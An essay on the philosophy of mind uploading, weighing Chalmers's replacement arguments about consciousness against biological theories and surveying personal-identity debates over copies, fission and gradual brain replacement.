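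A theory of vision may provide a better example. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds, controversially, that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. Judgments about experience involve areas at the front, which this local activity need not reach. If he is right, healthy people can have experiences that they cannot report. This would weaken the link between experience and judgment that Chalmers relies on, though failing to notice some experiences is a smaller failure than Joe's.

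Ann's case, in which a switch changes the color she sees, raises a similar question. Seth notes that people's experience can change without their experiencing the change. In experiments on *change blindness*, people often miss large changes to a scene, particularly if something interrupts their view. Ann's situation is quite different, though, because she is staring at the apple and thinking about its color. Chalmers has become less confident in the switch argument. According to Mogensen, he considered it the stronger of the two arguments in 1996 but by 2010 preferred the one about Joe.

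Searle's patient knows they are going blind, even as their voice reports seeing a red object, so they do not make Joe's mistake. But this means the patient's thoughts change while their brain functions as before, which most biological theorists would not want to accept. These theorists need an account in which the patient is neither secretly horrified, like Searle's, nor massively mistaken about their own experience, like Joe.

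### What if there is no fact about Joe?

Mogensen's account starts from a biological theory on which the experience of watching the game *is* a certain pattern of activity across the brain, much as water is H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. There is no exact number of neurons at which a mixture of cells and silicon stops being a brain.

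On Mogensen's account, Joe does not see pale pink. It is indeterminate whether he has the original vivid experience, and determinate that he has no other. The statement that a person in the series has the vivid experience is true of the original person and becomes gradually less true along the series, until it is false of Robot. One cannot truly say of any particular step that the person had the experience before it and lacked it afterward. No one in the series is definitely conscious and badly wrong about their experience.

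Nick Bostrom made a related suggestion in 2006, that Joe's experience is as vivid as the original but there is less of it. Mogensen replies that this leaves open what happens later in the series of replacements. If the quality stays the same until the quantity reaches zero, vivid experience still disappears suddenly.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents the replacement argument as an induction: replacing one neuron makes no difference, so replacing them all makes none. This version is weak because removing one grain from a heap also seems to make no difference, yet removing every grain leaves no heap. Chalmers's version doesn't rely on this kind of induction, which is why Mogensen has to describe the middle cases in detail.

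Mogensen's account is controversial partly because it requires borderline cases of consciousness, which Chalmers and many others think are impossible. Mogensen answers that evolution led from single cells to humans in small steps, so a sharp line between conscious and unconscious life is hard to believe.

The other part concerns the order of replacement. Suppose the surgeon first replaces all the neurons that handle vision and no others. A biological theorist would presumably say that Joe has lost his sight but kept his hearing. Joe would then be blind without noticing, the kind of error the account was supposed to avoid. Mogensen therefore has to hold that brain activity related to hearing is conscious only as part of a pattern covering the whole experience, so hearing cannot remain definitely conscious after vision has gone. He regards this *holism* as the weakest point in his reply, though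 Chalmers has also defended a form of holism about experience. A critic could reject holism in favor of a local theory like Lamme's, but that would weaken Chalmers's assumption about how well people know their experience.

Some philosophers believe that every vague word has a precise boundary that nobody can know. On this view, a single neuron would have to make the difference between vivid experience and none. Mogensen argues that this need not be mysterious. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter but the socks it describes stay just as bright. Eventually there is no sentence, and the description of bright socks disappears all at once. Experience might depend on the brain in the same way, with what it represents staying the same until nothing is left to represent it.

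Mogensen's reply shows that someone who already identifies experience with brain activity can consistently resist the argument, but it gives no one else a reason to accept that view. A drawback of the view is that whether a person is in pain could depend on whether their head still contains something that counts as a brain, even though every part works just as before.

### Could consciousness be like digestion?

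The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, replying to Chalmers in the collection *Intelligence Unbound*, suggests that consciousness may be a biological process that simulation does not reproduce. A computer can model every step of digestion, for example, without breaking down any food. Seth cites digestion and metabolism as functions that necessarily involve particular materials.

The usual answer is that some processes survive simulation, as in Chalmers's example of a simulated computer. A contributor to *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a simulated calculator, which really adds and multiplies. Another contributor agrees, but admits to having seen no compelling argument that consciousness is like calculation in this respect. If Pigliucci's comparison is applied to Joe, a biological theorist must say that his experience can disappear,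 as digestion would, while all his judgments about it continue.

Michael Hauskeller thinks philosophy cannot decide the matter. In *My Brain, My Mind, and I* (2012), he argues that an exact functional copy of a brain might have different experiences or none, and that we would have to build one to find out. But even then it would be hard to tell, because a good copy would say it was conscious whether or not it was.

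Godfrey-Smith has a more specific proposal about what simulation might leave out. Besides the spikes that pass from neuron to neuron, brains have slower or more diffuse electrical rhythms, which arise as ions move across the membranes of many cells. He conjectures that experience depends on the combination of the two. Part of his evidence comes from a 2020 experiment in which researchers showed fruit flies two objects that flickered at different rates. The flies usually attended to the larger one. The researchers then trained them to associate the smaller object with reward by using light to activate a reward circuit in their brains. The flies attended to the smaller object more, and a fast rhythm in their brains became synchronized with its flicker.

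This links the rhythms to attention, which is not the same as consciousness. And if the rhythms affect how neurons fire, a good isomorph would have to reproduce them too. Godfrey-Smith thinks that a conscious artificial system might not have to be alive or contain the same materials as a brain, but that it would need very different hardware from present computers.

Much recent biological naturalism is open to the same possibility. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) treats biological naturalism as a guide to which kinds of information processing matter for consciousness, and not as fundamentally incompatible with computational functionalism. People with such views may have little objection to organizational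 invariance itself. They mainly disagree with Chalmers about how much an isomorph would have to copy.

### From chips to software

Even if a brain full of chips were conscious, an upload would usually be a program on a computer somewhere else. One can easily imagine extending the replacement series to cover this case. First, each chip sends its calculations by radio to its own outside processor. Then one large computer takes over the work of all the processors. The patient would behave the same throughout, but it is less clear whether the functional organization would also stay the same.

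Billions of neurons in the brain act on one another directly and at the same time. A conventional computer can simulate them one at a time, reading a stored number for each neuron, calculating its next value and writing it back. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, distinguishes *representing* a process from *realizing* it. He argues that rapidly writing values to memory addresses only represents the brain's large-scale rhythms, and that experience would require a physical version of the process itself.

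Chalmers would deny that this makes a difference. In his story of the tiny person who does all the brain's work by updating marks on paper, the marks still affect one another in the right pattern, though only through that person's actions. Seth reports that the philosopher Derek Shiller has argued for a stricter standard, which requires parts to play their roles through causal powers of their own. Without it, we could divide a system into parts however we liked, and even a bucket of water might briefly count as having a brain's organization. Shiller thinks that current neural network models fail this test. A number in memory may fail it too, since it does nothing until a processor reads it.

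The difference between chips and software is especially sharp in the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory*. On this theory, consciousness depends on how much the parts of a physical system jointly constrain its past and future states, beyond what the parts do separately. This is determined by the causal structure of the hardware, whatever program is running. A conventional computer has a very different causal structure from a brain, so it could run a perfect emulation of one and have almost no experience. Chips wired together like neurons might have as much experience as the brain did. Someone who holds this theory could therefore accept neuron-by-neuron replacement but refuse the final move to a remote computer.

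The main objection to integrated information theory is that it is hard to test. Engineers can in principle "unfold" a network whose signals run in loops into one whose signals run only forward, with the same outputs for the same inputs. According to the theory, the looped network could be conscious and the forward-only one could not, yet both would give the same reports. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) extends the problem to functionalist theories by replacing a program with the shortest one that computes the same function. If a theory's verdict on consciousness changes, it no longer matches the reports, which have stayed the same. If the verdict can never change, the theory depends only on the reports and is trivial.

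Unfolding also poses a problem for the replacement argument. A surgeon could replace a whole brain region with an unfolded circuit that sends out the same signals. The patient would talk as before, but the region would no longer have the brain's internal organization. If Joe's normal behavior and beliefs are a reason to think he is still conscious, the same seems to hold for this patient. Chalmers can say that his principle covers only systems with the same fine-grained organization, and that the patient's beliefs may have changed when the organization did. He would then have to explain why changes inside a region can matter to consciousness while changes inside a single neuron cannot.

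Seth also worries about how software relates to time. Only the order of steps matters in an algorithm, so the computation would be the same if each step took a million years. Brain activity, however, happens in continuous physical time. This difference widens the gap that the switch argument left about speed, because a program can also stop and start, something a working mixture of chips and neurons could not do.

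The other worry concerns what Geoffrey Hinton has called *mortal computation*, which cannot be separated from the hardware that performs it. Ordinary software can move between machines, but this requires constant error correction, which uses a lot of energy. Brains use very little energy, so Seth suggests that any computing they do is probably mortal. That would be a problem for uploading, which depends on moving a mind to new hardware. Still, the brain's efficiency is evidence of how it does its work, and a machine that uses more energy might be able to do the same work.

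### Brown's simulated zombies

Richard Brown used simulated worlds to argue that a materialist can accept that zombies are possible. A zombie is physically identical to a conscious being but has no consciousness. Chalmers has long argued that if zombies are possible, consciousness must be something more than the physical.

Brown supposes that consciousness is a biological property, so that a perfect simulation of a conscious person would feel nothing. Brown then places this simulated person in a simulated world that copies our physics exactly. Brown says that the person is a physical duplicate of the original without consciousness, and therefore a zombie, even though the initial theory was materialist.

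Chalmers replies that a perfect simulation is not a physical duplicate, because the original brain contains neurons and the simulated one consists of processes in silicon. Even if it looks like a brain to other inhabitants of the simulated world, it isn't one. He compares it to the liquid on Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where something that looks and behaves like water has a different chemical makeup. Brown has described a *functional* duplicate without consciousness, which a biological materialist can allow without allowing zombies.

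This answers Brown's argument about zombies, but it does not make uploading any safer. A biological theorist expects an upload to be an unconscious functional duplicate. Chalmers adds that on such a view, consciousness must depend partly on the inner nature of whatever carries out the physical functions. To rule that out for uploads, he has to return to the examples of Joe and Ann.

### The premises in dispute

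Few of the critics deny that the original person is conscious or expect a brute jump in the laws of nature. For Seth, Cao and Godfrey-Smith, the crucial premise is that something other than neurons could reproduce enough of what neurons do. This is partly an empirical question, and learning more about the brain could make an isomorph look more or less feasible. For Block and Mogensen, the crucial premises are that a rational person cannot be massively wrong about their own experience and that there is always a fact about what someone like Joe experiences. More neuroscience may not settle whether these are true, since Joe would give the same answers in any experiment. Anyone who expects to become software on an ordinary computer must also assume that a program can have the brain's causal organization and not merely represent it, which the story about chips does not establish.

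## If a copy can exist beside you, can it be you?

Even if the functionalists are right that an upload would have the same kinds of experience as the original person, the upload might still be someone else. A molecule-for-molecule twin of Chalmers would have a brain with the same organization as his but would be a different person, so sameness of organization cannot be enough for survival.

The earlier person and the later one must also be connected in some further way. An upload has a connection that the twin lacks, because its memories come, through the scan, from things that happened to the original person, while the twin's memories don't come from Chalmers's life. That makes the upload a better candidate than the twin. But the same scan could produce an upload while the original person was still alive.

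### BioDave and DigiDave

In an example from Chalmers, technicians scan Dave's brain and start an upload without harming him. There are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. Both remember Dave's childhood and think of his house as home. BioDave will naturally regard himself as the original and DigiDave as a copy. It also seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's possessions and friends because he *is* Dave, and that DigiDave, who presumably has some rights, should have no claim to them.

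This leads to an argument for pessimism about uploading:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not identical to Dave in nondestructive uploading, then DigiDave is not identical to Dave in destructive uploading.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.

"Identical" here means numerically identical. The case for the second premise is that the scan, the program and the computer could be exactly the same in both procedures. The procedures would differ only in what happens to the biological brain, and destroying that brain does nothing to DigiDave. If DigiDave was merely a copy while BioDave was alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn the copy into Dave. On this argument, someone who chose destructive uploading would die and leave a digital twin behind.

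Much of the argument's force comes from a story Parfit tells in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). To travel to Mars, the narrator presses a green button, and a scanner destroys his body while recording the exact state of every cell. The information travels by radio to Mars, where a machine builds an exact replica out of new matter. Someone wakes up there with all the narrator's memories and even the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. He makes the trip many times, and it seems to him just a fast way to travel.

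One day the narrator presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that a new scanner records people without destroying them, and that he will soon be able to talk to himself on Mars by intercom. Then he learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and he will die within days. His replica tries to comfort him, promising to look after his wife and children and finish his book. But when the narrator pinches himself, the replica feels nothing. The process now looks like copying rather than travel, although the machine on Mars has done the same thing as before.

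Philosophers disagree about whether the person survived the earlier trips. In the 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38 percent accepted or leaned toward the view that teletransportation is survival, and 31 percent toward the view that it is death. Survival was the more common answer among those who favored a psychological theory of identity (67 percent to 22), and death was more common among those who favored a biological theory (70 percent to 12).

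Uploading also changes what the person is made of, which teletransportation does not. Walker (2011) argues in *Personal Identity and Uploading* that this makes no difference to identity if computers can have everything that matters about a person, such as thought and consciousness. If you could survive a move from one human body to another, you could also survive a move to a silicon one. So most of what philosophers have written about replicas also applies to uploads.

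### Can it depend on what happens to the original?

An optimist could reject the second premise by accepting a closest-continuer theory, under which DigiDave is Dave only if no closer match, such as BioDave, exists.

The drawback is that whether DigiDave is Dave depends on something outside DigiDave. Suppose Dave's brain is scanned in London and the upload starts running in Tokyo. If the technician in London destroyed the brain, Dave has woken up in Tokyo. If she forgot to, the being in Tokyo is a new person who has just come into existence, even though that being and its experiences are the same in both cases. Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable for survival to be "extrinsic" in this way.

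The theory also has a strange implication in Parfit's story. The narrator would do better if the scanner destroyed his body at once than if it left him alive with a damaged heart. If it destroys his body, the replica on Mars is his closest continuer, and he gets the replica's remaining forty years. If it leaves him alive, he is the closest continuer and gets only a few days.

The same scan could also start a thousand uploads. The general problem, which philosophers call the branching or multiplicity objection, is that many beings could have the same claim to be you, but there is only one of you. As Walker points out, if the original is gone and the copies are exactly alike, none of them is closest to the original. We could draw lots to choose one, but nobody would think the draw had discovered which one was the original person. If we say instead that none of them is, then Dave dies because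 the procedure produced a thousand uploads, when a single one would have saved him.

### Could both of them be Dave?

An optimist might reject the first premise instead and say that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, so presumably he is Dave too. Identity is *transitive*, meaning that if a = b and b = c, then a = c. So if BioDave and DigiDave are both Dave, they are the same person. That is very hard to accept, because BioDave might have a headache while DigiDave feels fine, and one person can't both have a headache and not have one.

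Copies would be numerically distinct even before they diverged. Walker imagines a thousand copies waking at the same instant in identical rooms. At that instant they would not differ psychologically, but there would still be a thousand of them.

The philosopher David Lewis found a way to avoid the contradiction by rethinking what a person is. According to *four-dimensionalism*, a person extends through time as well as space and has stages as parts, much as a road has stretches. Two roads can share a stretch and then separate. Parfit sets out how Lewis applies this to a person who divides. Call the stage before the division S, and the two later stages S₁ and S₂. There are two persons:

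C₁ = S + S₁  
C₂ = S + S₂

On this view, BioDave and DigiDave were always two persons with a shared past, and "Dave" named them both. DigiDave really did go to Dave's school, because the stages that went there belonged to both persons.

This view respects transitivity, but it means that how many people sat in Dave's chair last week depends on whether anyone uploads him next year. It also makes it hard to know what Dave is asking when he wonders before the scan whether he will survive, since two people are thinking that thought. Parfit asks whether, before the division, the present stage of one person has the right mental relation to the later stage of the other. It must, because the two people share the present stage. So if BioDave will die soon after the scan, the person who will be BioDave already has the same mental links to DigiDave's long future, which is not his, as to his own short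 one.

Four-dimensionalism also doesn't establish that you would become an upload. Four-dimensionalists generally think that any collection of stages, however unrelated, makes up a whole. There is an object made of the early stages of a trout and the late stages of a turkey, for instance, but no trout ever turned into a turkey. Goldwater (2021) concludes in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that even if some object includes both your present stages and an upload's later ones, it does not follow that you will become an upload. We also need to know which collections of stages are persons. Lewis's answer relies on mental continuity and connectedness, and a biological theorist would reject that criterion. So his view shows that two people could share a past without contradiction, but not that an upload would share yours.

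### Giving up identity and keeping what matters

Parfit thought it was a mistake to care so much about identity. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, he says he was drawn to philosophy by research on people whose brain hemispheres had been disconnected. Psychologists can show such a patient different things in the two halves of the visual field and get a separate written answer from each hand. Parfit imagines a simplified case in which the patient looks at a screen that is half red and half blue and has to write down the only color they can see. One hand writes "Red" and the other writes "Blue". He concludes that the patient has two streams of consciousness and sees only one color in each.

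The philosopher David Wiggins imagined surgeons dividing a brain and transplanting each half into a different body. Suppose this happened to you, and both of the resulting people had your character and seemed to remember your life. They can't both be you, because they are two different people, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. Parfit concludes that neither is you and that you have ceased to exist, but that this is "about as good - or as bad - as ordinary survival".

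To see why, suppose that only one of the transplants had worked. Most people would say that you had survived with half a brain. When the other transplant works too, that takes nothing away from your relation to the first person. *What Matters in Survival* expresses the idea in a formula:

PI = R + U

Personal identity can be analysed as a psychological relation between you and a later person, plus uniqueness, meaning that you have this relation to only one person. In ordinary life the two always come together, so we never need to ask which we care about. In fission, you have the relation to two people, so uniqueness is lost. But the existence of the second person makes no important difference to what your relation to the first is like in itself. So if identity is worth having, nearly all of its value must come from the psychological relation.

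Parfit builds relation R out of direct psychological connections. You have such a connection with your earlier self when you remember something that happened to you then, carry out an intention you formed then, or still have a belief you had then. *Connectedness* means having these direct connections, and it comes in degrees. It is *strong* if there are at least half as many connections from one day to the next as there are in the lives of nearly all actual people. *Continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Even if you remember hardly anything about a day twenty years ago, you are continuous with yourself on that day because each day in between was strongly connected to the next.

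Relation R consists of connectedness and continuity. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer, 2020) describes Parfit's view that these may have any cause. Normally the cause is the continued existence of your brain, but a scan and a radio signal would also do. Parfit compares this to an artificial eye that gives a blind person accurate visual experiences. We might argue about whether the person is really *seeing*, but what they have is just as good. The molecule-for-molecule twin does not have relation R to you, because nothing in your life caused the twin's memories.

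R can also hold between Dave and two successors without contradiction. Parfit (1993) explains that psychological continuity is transitive only if we follow it in one direction through time. Dave is continuous with both BioDave and DigiDave, but they are not continuous with each other, because to get from one to the other we would have to go back to Dave and then forward again.

This gives the optimist a new answer to the argument from nondestructive uploading. When both successors exist, DigiDave is not identical to Dave, so the first premise is true. But Dave has relation R to both of them. When the scan destroys the brain, he has relation R only to DigiDave, and on Parfit's psychological criterion DigiDave is then identical to Dave. Identity still depends on what happens to the original brain, as it does on the closest-continuer theory, but this is no longer a problem for the optimist because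 Dave gets what matters in both cases. If someone insists that DigiDave is never identical to Dave, the optimist can accept that conclusion and still deny that it is bad news.

Chalmers calls fission the optimist's best reply to the argument. He gives no separate reason, but the problems with the alternatives suggest one. An optimist who gives the fission reply does not have to claim that BioDave and DigiDave are one person, or that destroying a brain in London gives Dave something worth having that he would otherwise lack. Fission is also a problem everyone has to deal with, since surgeons could in principle divide a brain even if nobody ever built an upload.

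The two cases differ, though, because the two halves of a divided brain have equal claims to be the original person, while BioDave has all of Dave's brain and DigiDave has none. BioDave and DigiDave have equal claims only if psychological relations are what count. A pessimist who thinks the brain is what counts will say that Dave has been copied and nothing has divided. So the fission reply shows how an optimist can accept the case of BioDave and DigiDave, but it gives a biological theorist little reason to become an optimist.

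Another worry is whether DigiDave would have the same rights as BioDave if Dave survives as both, a question Chalmers finds uncomfortable. They can't both have sole ownership of Dave's house, and his wife may not accept both as her husband. But courts already divide property between people with equal claims, so this looks more like a practical difficulty than a reason to reject the fission reply.

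Walker describes the opposite problem, which arises if the law treats every replica as a new person. A man who believes he would survive as his replica could commit a murder, then step into a machine that destroys his body and makes a replica. The police would have to record a murder and a suicide and let the replica go. Walker thinks such consequences could favor a psychological theory if the metaphysical arguments are evenly balanced, though he doesn't argue that practical ethics should settle a metaphysical question. However, a legislature could make replicas answerable for their originals' crimes without deciding whether they are the same people.

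Parfit (1987) imagines that he is about to die and that a replica will look after his children and write the book he has planned. On his own view he has no reason to be concerned, but he admits that he would find this hard to believe. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* turns this difficulty into an objection. People usually want to become posthuman because they want to survive, and the paper argues that this makes sense only if survival is something deeper than a pattern of psychological or physical features. But the usual reasons for thinking that uploading would work assume that survival is nothing deeper than such a pattern.

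In *Should You Upload Your Mind?* (2023), Gäb raises a question that many people feel has been left out, which is whether any future experiences will be *his*. He thinks neither identity nor psychological continuity answers it. He imagines connecting your brain to his so that yours exactly mirrors the activity in his. You would see the flower on his table just as he does, but the experience would still be yours, not his. Similarly, an upload could have all his memories and thoughts, and he still would not know whether he would be there to experience them.

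This is a reasonable question, but it isn't specific to uploads. Gäb says he doesn't know how this self lasts from one day to the next in his own body either. He also holds that there is always a definite answer to whether an experience will be his. That view is hard to apply to a divided brain, because his self would have to go with the left half, the right half, both or neither, and both survivors would be equally sure it had come with them.

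### One play, many copies

Walker thinks "the same person" is ambiguous in the way "the same word" is. A page that contains the word "the" twenty times has twenty *tokens* of the word but only one *type*. Likewise, you and I can read the same play from different copies, and *Hamlet* survives even though Shakespeare's own manuscript is lost.

Walker uses this distinction against the argument that there can't be more than one of you because survival requires numerical identity and the copies are not numerically identical to one another. Applied to tokens of *Hamlet*, the argument fails because the play can survive without any particular copy. Applied to the type, it fails because every copy contains the same play. Walker thinks that persons are similar. Your body determines which token you are, and your psychology determines which type. On this view, destructive uploading destroys the token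 but preserves the type. After nondestructive uploading, BioDave is the same token and type as Dave, while DigiDave is only the same type, which explains why BioDave seems to have the better claim to be Dave.

Walker also tries to show that preserving the type can be worth the loss of the token. Most of the students and friends he asked would refuse to enter Parfit's machine. He then imagines that you will have a massive stroke within twelve hours, which will destroy many of your memories and much of your intelligence. Aliens can make a replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one of you can live. Most people he asked would rather the replica survived, even though he stipulates that the choice is purely selfish and that you would prefer living with the damage to dying.

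In another of his stories, we discover that aliens have been replacing everyone's body with an exact replica every night to protect us from radiation. If survival required keeping the same body, you would have existed only since last night. Hardly anyone would conclude that their children were not really theirs. That prediction seems fair, but the replicas would have the same convictions whether or not they were the original people, so the stories are better evidence of what we believe about survival than of whether we would survive.

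An exact twin poses a more serious problem for this account. If psychology alone fixes a person's type, then you and your exact twin are the same type, and your type survives if someone kills you and spares the twin. Yet hardly anyone facing the killer would count that as surviving. Walker could require the later token to be a copy of the earlier one, but then survival would depend in large part on a causal relation like Parfit's R rather than on the type.

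### Uploads and faxes

Goldwater is more skeptical, although he too compares people with books. As a child he could not understand how his father's fax machine sent a sheet of paper down a telephone line, or why the paper was still there afterwards. The machine had sent only instructions, which another machine used to print a duplicate. He thinks uploading also transfers only information, so you can be uploaded only if you are information.

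If a copy could be you, you would be an *abstract object*, something that can exist in many places at once because it is not any particular physical thing. A novel is an abstract object, so a novelist whose manuscript burns after being scanned still has the novel. A painter whose painting burns after being scanned has only a picture of it. Most theories of personal identity treat people more like paintings. Goldwater thinks this is true even of theories based on memory, which may seem compatible with surviving an upload. When philosophers imagine memories moving to a new body, they often imagine a brain transplant, which moves the original, like mailing a letter. Scanning the brain makes a copy, like faxing the letter.

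If minds are abstract, the multiplicity objection no longer applies. BioDave and DigiDave can be physical instances of one mind, just as two volumes on a shelf can be instances of one novel. But the philosopher Eric Olson objects to treating people as abstract objects, because abstract objects don't do anything. Goldwater suggests that their physical embodiments could act for them, and that abstract objects can change, as a symphony does when its composer revises it. He offers these only as possible replies for defenders of uploading, and does not claim that minds are abstract.

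Goldwater also uses the fax comparison against Chalmers's main argument for optimism, that if Dave survives gradual uploading, he also survives instant uploading. Goldwater replies that gradual uploading isn't uploading. If you replace a sheet of paper fiber by fiber, you may still have the same sheet, but you haven't faxed it. In the same way, someone with a silicon brain is a cyborg who has had many parts replaced, and it doesn't follow that they could survive as data sent to another machine. Pigliucci makes a similar criticism.

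The objection does expose a weakness in the argument. Replacing a whole brain at once inside Dave's skull is different from running a scan of it on a computer somewhere else, and speeding up the replacement does not show that what holds for the first also holds for the second. But in one version of gradual uploading, each device sends its processing by radio to an outside computer, so Dave's mental processes end up there one neuron at a time. This seems to be both replacement of parts and transmission, and Goldwater would have to say which it counts as.

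Goldwater considers only whether uploading preserves identity, and sets aside Parfit's claim that something other than identity matters. If he is right, an upload of a concrete person is never that person. But someone who accepts the fission reply can agree and still think that being uploaded is about as good as surviving.

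## Can a person survive being replaced a little at a time?

In destructive gradual uploading, there is only one working brain at every stage, so an original and a copy never exist side by side. Chalmers's main argument for optimism starts from this case.

### A hundred small steps

Chalmers supposes that a surgeon replaces 1 percent of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job. The surgeon replaces another 1 percent every month, and finishes after 100 months. Chalmers takes it for granted here that functional isomorphs stay conscious, so Dave has the same kind of experiences throughout. Call Dave before the first operation Dave₀, and the system after n months Daveₙ. The argument is:

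1. For every n below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is identical to Daveₙ.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave.

The second premise only applies the transitivity of identity repeatedly. Many other relations are not transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* gives the example of an elderly woman who remembers her career as a lawyer. The lawyer remembered paying a library fine as a student, but the elderly woman has forgotten the fine, so her memory does not reach back to the student. Yet if she is the lawyer, and the lawyer is the student, then she is the student.

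So anyone who thinks Dave does not survive has to reject the first premise. It is hard to see how changing 1 percent of a brain could turn one person into another. If a critic says it could, the surgeon can use smaller pieces, down to single neurons, and the critic must then say that replacing one neuron can kill a person. Neurons die in everyone's brain, so the critic would also have to worry that this ordinary loss kills us without our noticing.

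### Is the argument a trick?

The argument looks like a *sorites*, the heap puzzle in which a single grain of wheat is still a heap if removing one grain never matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), a real sorites requires a series of cases in which neighbors differ only slightly, and a description that is true of the first case and false of the last.

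Each case in Dave's series differs only slightly from the next, but the two sides disagree about whether the last case is Dave. We can tell that the heap argument goes wrong because we already know that one grain is not a heap, but we have no such prior knowledge that Dave₁₀₀ isn't Dave. Some arguments of this form also have conclusions that almost everyone accepts. For example, a person who lives one more day is still the same person, so someone who lives another ten thousand days is too.

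Still, the comparison weakens the case for the first premise. The claim that such a small change can't matter seems just as plausible for grains of wheat, where it leads to a false conclusion, so Chalmers needs another reason to think that Dave survives.

A pessimist has to explain how Dave goes from existing to not existing. One way is to say that there is a sharp boundary, as some philosophers say about heaps, so that the loss of one particular neuron would kill Dave, though no one could ever discover which. Another is to say that in the middle of the series there is no fact about whether the patient is Dave. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, thinks we resist this because we picture our own future from the inside, and we cannot picture a borderline case of having an experience. But something can be possible even if we cannot picture it. Chalmers also finds indeterminate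 survival counterintuitive, but he asks why anyone should think that Dave is gradually killed, when he might exist throughout.

### Surviving by degrees

The pessimist could also set identity aside and say that survival comes in degrees. On this view, each system in the series survives to a large degree as the next one and to a smaller degree as later ones, so the operations kill Dave slowly.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each operation preserves 99 percent of what matters in survival and that the losses compound. After n operations the share that remains is 0.99ⁿ. It drops to about half after 69 operations, and after all 100 it is

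0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Dividing the replacement into smaller steps would not preserve much more of what matters if the loss at each step shrank only in proportion. If each of N steps loses 1/N of whatever is left, the fraction remaining at the end is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which approaches 1/e, or about 37 percent, as N grows. Replacing 10¹¹ neurons one by one would therefore give nearly the same result as replacing them in a hundred operations.

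A defender of gradual uploading will reject the 99 percent figure. By assumption, each circuit does what the tissue did, so after every operation Dave has all the memories, plans and habits he had before. If those are what matter, each step preserves 100 percent, and so does the whole series. Only the share of original tissue falls. Someone who counts that as a loss assumes that the tissue matters, but then the final figure should arguably be zero, since no original tissue is left.

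*Surviving, to Some Degree*, by Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, defends the idea that survival comes in degrees. In its example, Freddie is a miner whose employer will put a backup of his mind into a new body if he dies. A dangerous job would give him 100 units of well-being but carries an 80 percent chance that the mine will collapse and kill him. Going for coffee instead would give him a certain 50. Just after a backup, Freddie regards the person it would produce as himself to degree 0.9. Mining is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 92, so he takes the job. Nine months later, he regards the person the same backup would produce as himself only to degree 0.25. Mining is now worth 40, so he goes for coffee.

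Many people might well choose as Freddie does, though the paper concedes that someone could explain his choices as uncertainty about whether the backup will be him at all. Either way, the example doesn't count against gradual uploading. The backup becomes a worse successor the longer Freddie lives after making it, whereas Dave₁₀₀ has lived through everything up to the present. Even someone who accepts that survival comes in degrees needs a separate reason to score Dave₁₀₀ below 1.

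Chalmers responds to the idea that gradual uploading is a gradual death by noting that the matter in our brains is replaced over the years anyway. If gradual replacement kills, we may all be dying gradually already. He concludes that insofar as we ordinarily survive for many years, we could survive gradual uploading too.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that survival requires the same matter, but a weaker reply to biological theorists. Ordinary turnover mostly puts new molecules into living cells of the same kind, and many neurons last a lifetime. A biological theorist can say that turnover maintains a living organ, whereas the surgeon is removing it.

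### One unbroken stream

Chalmers's other reason for thinking that Dave lasts concerns his experience during the process. Suppose the surgeon replaces the neurons one at a time over several hours while Dave stays conscious. Then:

1. Dave's consciousness continues from each moment to the next, because replacing a neuron or a small group of neurons does not interrupt it.
2. If it continues from each moment to the next, it continues throughout the process.
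3. If it continues throughout, there is a single stream of consciousness from beginning to end.
4. If there is a single stream, the original person survives.

Chalmers finds it uncomfortable to deny any of these steps, but it can be done. The first assumes that the chips preserve experience. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue will say that Dave's experience fades as the chips go in, so this step is only as strong as the arguments about Joe and Ann.

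The second step is almost trivial if "continues throughout" only means that there is no gap. If it means that Dave's last experience is directly joined to his first, the step could fail for the same reason that the elderly woman's memory does not reach back to the student. The first reading is weaker and therefore safer, but the later steps then need more argument. The third step would fail if the stream divided along the way, as in gradual fission, but nothing in Dave's operation divides it.

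The fourth step is the most doubtful. A biological theorist who ties survival to the whole organism, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *brute-physical*, can deny it. On this view, if surgeons moved the thinking part of your brain into another head, you would be the organism left behind with an empty skull, much as if you had donated a liver, and the stream of consciousness would have left you.

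Someone with this view might still agree that Dave survives. Weber points out that replacing the brain need not kill the rest of the organism. If the chips sit inside Dave's skull and his body goes on living, the organism survives. Dave would be in danger only if an outside computer took over the processing and his body died.

Chalmers has become less sure of the fourth step. In 2010 he thought that once we know there is a continuous stream, whether the person survives is no longer really an open question. In his 2012 reply, he is less certain because he can't dismiss as inconceivable a stream that starts with one subject and ends with another, perhaps because nonphysical selves swap in and out of it. He still thinks continuity could be our best guide to survival, even if it is not infallible. This possibility doesn't threaten uploading in particular, since selves that could swap during surgery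 could also swap during ordinary life.

Blackmore, in *She won't be me*, rejects the idea of a lasting subject. She holds that whenever she seems to be conscious there is a new, short-lived self, and that a moment earlier there may have been a different one or none. If she is right, nobody survives either gradual uploading or an ordinary day in the way we naturally imagine.

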